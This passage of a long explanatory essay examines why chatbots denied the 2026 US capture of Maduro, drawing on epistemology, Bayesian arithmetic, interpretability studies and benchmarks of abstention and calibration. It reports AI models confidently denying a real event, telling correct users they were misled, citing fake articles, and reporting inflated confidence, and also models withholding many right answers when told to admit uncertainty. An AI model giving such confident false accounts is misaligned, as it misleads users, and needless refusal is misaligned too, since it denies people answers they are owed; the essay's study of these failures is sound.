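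ChatGPT then explained the user's supposed mistake. It listed things the United States had not done, described recent tensions between the two countries, and suggested that "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" had caused the confusion. Perplexity gave a similar explanation and added that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". A Perplexity spokesperson later told WIRED that the company's software had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a "lower-tier model".

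CJR argues that replies like these add to the harm, because they tell people who have the facts right that someone has manipulated them. It also calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because the answer mentioned late 2025. That seems generous, since the date applies only to the statement about who was president, and the denial that there had been any such invasion had no date.

The denials did not last long. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later and the problem was gone. Commenters on Slashdot also got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon. Marcus supposes OpenAI had patched this particular question. A web search would have produced the same change, and CJR's retest two days later did involve one.

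### Other denials

On January 5, Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok a set of questions about Maduro's capture, and most of them answered accurately. But Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a personal blog post from April 2026, records a long argument in which ChatGPT kept denying that the capture had happened, though it had eventually accepted the rise of the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi.

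The blogger asked Claude for an explanation, and its answer was that the difference might depend on how much text about each subject existed near the end of ChatGPT's training data. One model's explanation of another's behavior is poor evidence, but this one fits the finding that measured cutoffs vary with the kind of question.

Two web pages about the chatbots' answers to WIRED's question repeated the error by treating the raid as fiction. *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) has a heading about responses to "a Fictional Crisis". The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* describes the question as "a fabricated scenario" and so presents ChatGPT's error as a success. It isn't clear whether a person or a model wrote either page. If models did, those models denied the raid even though they had an account of WIRED's test to work from. Either way, the pages may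 appear in later search results and training data.

These cases show that denials happen in products that millions of people use, but not how often. Each case comes from one or a few conversations, and people are more likely to publish a chatbot's absurd replies than its sensible ones.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

ChatGPT's reply reads like the conclusion of a short argument:

1. If this had happened, I would know of it.
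2. I do not know of it.
3. So it did not happen.

The reply doesn't show that the network worked through these steps. A model that had only learned the style of fact-checking articles could write much the same thing. The argument is still worth testing, because people use it all the time and are often right to.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011) used the first premise as a title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In a column for the Illinois Times, he calls the argument the "no news shortcut" and gives an example of when it is safe to use. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can assume it is still standing. He also describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because the friend thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the change had received little news coverage.

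*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a philosophy paper on when such reasoning fails, illustrates Goldberg's conditions with a woman called Victoria, who works in Manhattan. The paper has her overhear a co-worker say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the newspapers she relies on would have told her. Goldberg sets five conditions for an inference like hers to give knowledge, and we can apply them to a model with no search tool and data up to September 2024:

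| Condition | What it requires | The model and the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Someone reports on matters of this kind | Met |
| Reliable coverage | Those sources reliably find and publish such news | Met |
| Sufficient interval | Enough time has passed for them to do so | Met within hours |
| Silence | The person has come across no such report | Met |
| Receptivity | The person would come across a report if there were one | Not met |

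Victoria would also fail the last condition if she had spent the previous sixteen months in a cabin with no phone signal. Her reasoning would feel the same to her, but it would be useless for questions about anything that had happened since she left.

So the first premise is sound for a major event well before the cutoff, weakens gradually for events closer to it, and is false for anything after it. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that news must have spread beyond the source that first picked it up before its absence means much. News of an event from the last weeks of the training data may not have spread far. The premise is also weak, at any date, for matters that reporters neglect. In another example from *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a white worker in 1980s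 Detroit wrongly rejects a claim that the police routinely stop Black drivers without reason, because his newspaper hasn't reported it.

The second premise, "I do not know of it", depends on the model's judgment of its own memory, which can be wrong. On FinDendro, GPT-5 often picked the right figure while claiming not to know it. The premise still holds for the raid, because a model is much less likely to fail to recall the capture of a president than a month-end share price.

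According to the same paper, Goldberg also separates knowledge from justification, holding that a person can be justified in reaching a false conclusion this way if she is properly sensitive to whether the conditions are likely to hold. If war had been declared but the newspapers could not report it for an hour, and Victoria considered the question during that hour, she would be wrong but not unreasonable. For a model, the equivalent sensitivity would include a rough idea of its cutoff and of today's date. If a model mistakes the end of its training data for the present, its argument is good but relies on a false date.

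### How much the lack of a record should count

We can put numbers on this with Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability the model would give the event before considering whether it has a record of it. Let m be the chance that the model would have no record even if the event had happened. If the model never has a record of an event that didn't happen, then

P(event | no record) = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose that training data covers 99% of events of this size before the cutoff and none after it. If L is the probability that the event, if real, would fall after the cutoff, then

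m = L + (1 − L) × 0.01

With even odds, π is 0.5. If the event would certainly predate the cutoff, m is 0.01 and the probability that it happened falls to 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%, so a flat denial would be reasonable. If it would certainly postdate the cutoff, m is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. If the model assigns an 80% chance to a date after the cutoff, m is 0.802 and the probability is 0.401 / 0.901, or about 45%.

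| Chance that the event would fall after the cutoff (L) | Result from even odds | Result from a 10% starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 34% | 5% |
| 80% | 45% | 8% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

To get from even odds to below 5%, the model would have to assign the later date a probability of less than about 4%. Such a low probability is hard to defend when users may be asking more than a year after the training data ends.

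The last column shows another way a model can come to deny a claim. If the story seems far-fetched, the model starts at 10%, and with 80% on the later date it ends at 8%. The result is low mainly because the starting probability was low, since the missing record reduced it by only two points. The model should therefore present its doubt as a judgement of plausibility ("this would surprise me") and not as a report about the world ("this did not happen").

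*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability, criticises the suggestion, made during the Second World War, that a lack of sabotage confirmed the existence of a Japanese-American "fifth column" of secret saboteurs. However likely such a group was to hold off, a lack of sabotage was even more likely if no group existed, so it was evidence against the idea. By the same reasoning, a missing record can never support the claim that an event happened. But if the event would certainly fall after a model's training cutoff, the model would have no record of it whether or not it happened, so the missing record is not evidence either way.

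The 99% figure suits big events in the middle of the training period. If the data covers only 60% of comparable events from its final months, m is 0.4 for those events, and a 50% estimate that such an event happened falls only to 29%. Even a model that correctly placed an event just before its cutoff would therefore have no grounds for flatly denying that it happened.

### When doubt is right

People also ask chatbots about things that never happened, often with the same wording they would use for real events. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, to write questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine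 had bombed the monastery.

That question has the same structure as WIRED's. Both ask for the reason behind a startling recent event and assume it happened. Across the whole test, the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A model trained to accept whatever a question assumes would have done well on the Maduro question and badly on NPR's.

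Full Fact found an example of too little doubt. When asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles.

Suppose 100 users each ask a model with no search tool about a different startling recent event, and 30 of the events are real. If the model denies them all, it makes 30 confident errors, and if it accepts them all, it makes 70. If it replies that it has no record of the event and that the event, if real, would have happened after its training data ends, it makes no errors, but 70 users don't learn that the story they asked about is false.

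The third policy therefore has a real drawback, and a developer worried about propaganda might prefer the first. The model can reduce the drawback by adding what it knows. It could tell someone asking about the monastery which country had been shelling the other's cities up to the model's cutoff, and let them draw the conclusion. But a general sense of what is plausible would have helped little on January 3, when the implausible story was true.

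### A familiar name and the default to decline

Research into the internal workings of models suggests one reason they answer when they should decline. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that also traced how the model adds 36 and 59, Anthropic researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which represent known entities and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" features.

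When someone asks Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name suppresses the "can't answer" features and the model answers "basketball". The researchers also asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. This name did not suppress those features, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model answered that he played chess.

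The suppression can also happen when it shouldn't. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Haiku probably recognised his name, which was enough to suppress the default, but had not learned which papers he wrote.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something similar in Google's open Gemma 2 models. Some internal features responded to films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model could recall facts about, and others responded to those it couldn't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat version decline to answer questions about familiar names, while strengthening the "known" features made it more likely to invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

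This may also apply to the news. "Nicolás Maduro", "Venezuela" and "the United States" are very familiar names. If they suppress the model's default of declining to answer, it answers from what it has stored about them, and ChatGPT had stored that Maduro was president. If this hypothesis is right, a model should be more likely to give a confident wrong answer about a famous person's latest scandal than about an unknown person's.

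The hypothesis explains why a model answers at all, but not why it rejects the premise. A model whose default to decline had been suppressed could just as well have treated the raid as real and made up a reason for it. Familiar names also can't be the full explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the same names that morning and first answered that it had no information. Training in how to handle dates, or instructions in the system prompt, might account for the difference.

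Neither study tested new events involving familiar people. A direct test would ask a model about real events before the cutoff, real events after it and invented events, all involving the same well-known person. Researchers would record the known-entity features in each case, then weaken them and see whether the model said "I don't know" more often about events after the cutoff but not about earlier ones. If it said so more often about both, the features would only control how willing the model is to answer in general.

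### Fourteen models and 750 recent events

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) offers broader evidence than a few published conversations. It introduces EHQ-3000, a set of 3,000 questions. Of these, 750 concern real events after the models' training cutoffs, split evenly among politics, science and technology, sports, world events and economics. The rest concern invented people and things, obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer.

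They ran 14 models in August 2026 with search and other tools switched off, and rejected any response for which the provider reported reasoning tokens. A program classified each reply as declining to answer, a hedged answer, an unhedged right answer or an unhedged wrong answer. These classes differ from the four types of reply at the start of the section. An invented detail, an outdated answer and a flat denial could all count as unhedged wrong answers, so the study can't show which is most common.

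On the post-cutoff questions, 4.8% of replies (about 500 of roughly 10,500) were correct and unhedged. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, and others may have been correct because stated cutoffs are imprecise. The remaining 95% include replies in which a model declined or hedged, so not all of them were errors.

Şenol and colleagues combine three measures into a score they call the Epistemic Honesty Quotient:

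EHQ = 0.30 × R + 0.45 × (1 − W) + 0.25 × (1 − ECE)

R is the share of replies that decline or hedge, and W is the share that are unhedged and wrong. ECE is the expected calibration error, calculated only on unhedged answers, using the confidence each model stated in a separate turn. The researchers set the weights by judging how much each measure matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged 86% of the time, gave unhedged wrong answers 11% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.42, for a score of 0.80.

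The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. They pool all four kinds of question, as do the other figures here for a selection of the models:

| Model | Declined or hedged | Unhedged and wrong | Unhedged and right | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 16% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.51 |
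| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 13% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 54% | 9% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 9% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 7% | 0.31 |

When the researchers put the missing answers back into the documents, GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 questions right, so an inability to read doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-5 was far more cautious about FinDendro's facts from after the training cutoff, but it is a different model, could reason before answering, and had "I do not know" as a listed option.

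In all four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer one scored higher, by 0.05 on average. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend. The newer models may also have had an easier test, because the researchers tested every model on the same events, which tend to fall closer to a newer model's cutoff.

The largest problem for anyone interested in recent events is that the study has no matching questions about events before the cutoff. A high rate of declining could therefore mean either that the models detect the limits of their knowledge well or that they tend to decline questions in general. A model that declined every question about the news would do very well on the first two measures, though it would be useless. The researchers could rule out such indiscriminate declining for the documents, because in 95.8% of matched pairs the models declined or hedged when the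 answer was missing and gave it correctly when it was there.

### How far the labels can be trusted

A program that sorts replies by fixed rules, such as looking for particular phrases, can misread them. It could miss "As of my last update, the champion was...", which a person might regard as a hedge. Şenol and colleagues had two people independently label 560 of the replies, ten from each model for each kind of question, without knowing which model had written them.

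The two people agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The program agreed less well with the final human labels, with a kappa of only 0.41 across the four classes. This rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged the classes into two, one for replies that declined or hedged and one for replies that did neither. Of the replies that people labeled as declining or hedging, the program put 23% in the unhedged classes.

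As a result, the program understated the share of declined or hedged replies in the sample by about 14 percentage points and overstated the share of unhedged wrong answers by about 15. The figures in the table come from the program, so the true rates of confident error are probably lower.

The program understated caution by 11.6 points less for the four Claude models than for the other ten. Combined with the overall average, this implies an understatement of about 6 points for the Claude models and 17 for the rest. By the program's labels for all 3,000 questions, the Claude models declined or hedged 82% of the time on average and the others 41%. If the sample is representative, correcting for this bias shrinks the gap from 41 points to about 29. The Claude models were still the four most cautious by the human labels, though no model had more than 40 labelled replies.

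Stated confidence was even less reliable after a model had declined to answer. The researchers told the models to report a confidence of zero if they had given no answer. The models did so for between 7% and 80% of the questions they declined, depending on the model. Some models reported 95% or more, apparently as their confidence in the decision to decline. A product that displayed this number beside the reply would mislead its users.

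The results also hint indirectly that familiar names aren't the main cause of confident errors about recent events. Across the 14 models, scores on questions about invented people and things had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on questions about post-cutoff events. Invented names are unfamiliar, while many recent events involve familiar ones, so if familiar names were the main cause, a model could easily do well on one kind of question and badly on the other. The high correlation fits better with a general tendency to answer, which training could raise or lower for both kinds at once. However, it doesn't rule out an effect of familiar names within each model, and four of the 14 models come from a single developer.

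## Why training rewards an answer over "I don't know"

In the tests by Şenol and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged about three times as often as GPT-4o mini on the same questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can make a model so willing to answer, and much of the later research builds on it. According to the paper, pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if the text contains none. Later stages of training should remove them, but developers judge the results with tests that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

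The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

### Why predicting text produces errors

If the training text never mentions someone's birthday or anything else about them, a model will give each of the 365 dates about the same probability. If it names one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could answer "I don't know", but pretraining rewards a model for matching the training text, and documents that discuss a person's birthday usually give the date.

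Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general bound by comparing two tasks, producing a valid answer and recognising one. In the recognition test, half the answers are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. The model's error rate when it produces answers then satisfies

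error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own answers exceed the probability threshold with how often answers in the training text do.

For the unknown birthday, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it classifies every date as invalid. It therefore misclassifies only the true dates, which are half the examples, for a misclassification rate of one half. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". No answer exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, close to the actual error rate of 99.7%.

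If the training text always gave a date, a model that always said "I don't know" would escape the bound because δ would rise to 1. But it would imitate the text poorly, and pretraining adjusts the network to reduce that kind of mismatch.

The researchers estimate how many facts a model is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then right after pretraining, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

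*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the argument, concludes that adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not prevent most hallucinations. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact, which is little evidence of whether the model has it. For example, someone writing an obituary knows the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries learns to supply a date even when it doesn't know the right one.

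Even so, errors are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for anything else.

### How well the bound fits sums and news

Counting how often facts appear in the training text can't explain errors in long sums. A model has to have seen a person's birthday, because nothing else about the person predicts it, but a sum follows a rule, and a model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen the total. The correct total of two random 20-digit numbers almost certainly appears nowhere in the training text.

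Kalai and colleagues put networks that represent a rule badly in a separate category, "poor models". They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The network receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D. Writing out the steps of a long calculation helps with carries in much the same way.

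We can learn very little about a lost carry from the bound itself. Suppose a model gives the correct total a probability of 0.42 and the total with a lost carry 0.55. With about 10²⁰ possible wrong totals, the threshold is so low that both answers count as valid. But the recognition test picks wrong totals at random, so it almost never includes the one with the lost carry, and the model classifies nearly every total correctly. The bound then only guarantees that the error rate is at least roughly zero, but the real rate is 58% if the software samples from these probabilities.

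A second theorem, for multiple-choice questions, fits better:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

C is the number of choices, and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the network could achieve. If the only choices are the two totals and no setting could tell them apart better than a coin toss, the error rate must be at least 2 × ½ × ½, or one half. That is correct, but it takes for granted that the network can't tell the totals apart, which is the weakness that needs explaining. The noisy carries that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B explain more.

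A question about last week's news looks more like the unknown birthday, since the answer is missing from the training text, but the Turing estimate doesn't apply to it. The estimate covers only gaps in the kind of material the text was drawn from. Even if every fact in the text appeared a hundred times, the text would contain nothing about the month after it was collected. Pretraining also keeps δ small only for text like the training text. A model could answer "I don't know" to every question about later events without becoming any worse at predicting earlier documents, so the bound doesn't imply that it must make errors about those events.

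Outdated answers are also hard to explain with the theorem, because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. "Maduro is president of Venezuela" was accurate when people wrote it in 2024, so a model that repeats it in 2026 has learned its training text correctly even though the answer is outdated.

The problem is easier to see in an earlier version of the theory. According to *Innovation* (2026), that version has no separate notion of truth and treats anything the source of the documents could contain as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By this definition, a model with data up to 2024 would be hallucinating if it correctly reported the raid on Caracas, but not if it said Maduro was still in power.

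### Tests that pay for guessing

The second part of the argument applies to both kinds of question. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

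Kalai and colleagues show the effect on two OpenAI models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was less accurate in the first test because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got slightly more right, 21.8% against o4-mini's 20.2%.

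Scoring models by accuracy also conflicts with OpenAI's own rules. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts expressing uncertainty ahead of giving confident information that may be wrong, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues note that the December 2025 version ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it doesn't say how much worse a wrong answer is. A developer needs to know that to decide whether a model should answer when it has a 60% chance of being right.

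Test scores influence training indirectly, by helping developers choose which data, methods and models to keep. In reinforcement learning, the incentive can also act directly, because the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that when a program can check the answers, the usual reward is also all or nothing. A model then does best by answering whenever it has any chance of being right.

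This explanation fits arithmetic well, because a program can check any sum. For news, the habit of answering would have to carry over from other questions, since a test written before a model's training data ends can't include questions about later events. That seems plausible, but Kalai and colleagues' experiments use factual questions with settled answers and don't test whether the habit carries over.

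### What a wrong answer should cost

To remove the incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. Call this threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

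Take the earlier example of a 50-digit sum that a model has about a 60% chance of getting right. A model without search might have a 10% chance of guessing the exact score of last night's football match. Under different thresholds, answering would earn the following on average:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Sum (60% chance) | Match score (10% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
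| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −8.0 |

Ordinary grading rewards both guesses. At a threshold of 0.75, the same guess at the sum, which has a 60% chance of being right, loses an average of 0.6 points. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t, the threshold, for abstaining. At 0.75, the model would then average 0.6 points by guessing and always get 0.75 by abstaining.

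The rule works only if the model estimates its chance of being right fairly accurately. A model that overestimates its chance of getting the sum right, putting it at 95%, will answer even at a threshold of 0.9 and lose 3 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four frontier models, again with SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows average scores, first for plain accuracy with no rule in the question, then with a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

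| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also withheld some right ones. Developers would reject it for every model if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for every model if they used the penalty.

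The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

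A model may abstain more because its instructions mention abstaining, regardless of the threshold they set. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

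Without the extra line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, even though the rule requires them to abstain more. Some of their decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure. Up to 40% of one version's decisions broke this pattern across five thresholds, but the average was 13.5%.

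The models might have followed the rule badly because they didn't know their chances of being right. So Moon showed them each of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. Some may have relied on their own opinion of the answer instead of the stated probability.

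Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the probability of "yes" into an estimated chance of being right, and had a program give the answer only if that estimate met the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the program answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. The results depend on how well the conversion suits the questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the results at 0.75 were worse than if the program had abstained on every question.

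Larger models respond better to such instructions, but they may withhold right answers as a result. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. After each abstention they made the model guess, to count the right answers it had withheld.

| Instructions to GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
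|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53% | 99% | 5% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% | 88% |
| Stated payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 81% | 64% |

When simply asked to admit uncertainty, the model declined to answer more than half of the questions it would otherwise have got right. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, answered only 0.2% of the questions when given the same request.

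The third set of instructions asked for the model's confidence, listed principles such as avoiding assumptions without evidence, and gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right, p, is above 70%, because the expected score for answering, 2p − 1, must be more than 0.4. A model that followed this rule would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. GPT-5 mini got 36% wrong, so it still answered some questions it should have declined.

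### Other reasons for misplaced confidence

Scoring rules may explain why models guess, but don't fully explain why they report high confidence when asked. One possible cause is preference training, which fine-tunes a model on preferences between answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, suggest that if people prefer assured answers, this training could teach a model to report more confidence than it should.

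In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training caused the change.

Moon compared the same four open models before and after preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as the probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, rose in all four models. The average rise was 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. When Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single constant, called a temperature, calibration was about the same after preference training as before it. Discrimination also hardly changed. Preference training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without removing the information in them. The models also scored better under the stated threshold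 rule after this training, so a rise in token probabilities doesn't necessarily mean more confident errors.

A model's confidence may also be wrong simply because it is a noisy measure. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and answered 79% of the questions correctly. They were overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect when they see it in people.

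The researchers built one of the sets, LifeEval, to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
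| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but not by enough. A model that gave 60% confidence for every answer would show an extreme version of this pattern, overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even with no incentive to bluff. A model that had only learned to sound sure should have been overconfident on the easy questions too. The hard-easy effect therefore suggests that part of the problem is poor information about difficulty. If the effect extends to arithmetic, which the study didn't test, models should be most overconfident on the longest sums.

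The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true chance of 54.2%, while the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5%, against 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the groups also differed in other ways, and the chat group included some small or older models.

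Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that a model's stated confidence partly measures its readiness to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". In the main tests, four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, each answered the same two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning.

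Confidence ratings on a ten-level verbal scale predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probability. Token probability was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal ratings.

The difference alone doesn't prove much, because if a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below 70%, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly, even if it was a real but imprecise estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability explained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, pushing the activations in a direction linked to stated confidence also changed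 how often the model abstained.

In the same experiment, models in all eight combinations abstained more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, by 3 to 22 percentage points. But the overall abstention rate ranged from 6% to 83%. Whether a model abstains can therefore depend more on its general willingness to answer than on whether that particular answer is right.

### Training a model to abstain

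If the reward causes the guessing, changing the reward should reduce it. Wu and colleagues tried this with a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and about 17,000 maths problems. They first put a random threshold in each question and rewarded the model by the t/(1 − t) rule. The model learned to abstain, but the threshold had little effect on when it did so. It refused too many questions even at a threshold of zero, where it should always answer, and its accuracy there often fell below that of a model trained with the ordinary reward.

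Moon had similar trouble with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of when to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered about 1% of questions. It withheld 94 to 95% of the correct answers whose estimated chance of being right was above 75%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered to more than 90%, so the model had learned something closer to reacting to particular wording than judging what it knew. Moon also cites a reinforcement-learning study in which training a model to abstain can lead it to abstain every time.

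Wu and colleagues had more success when the model always answered and also stated its confidence. They chose a reward that a model can maximise only by being honest. With a stated confidence of c, the reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

2pc − c²

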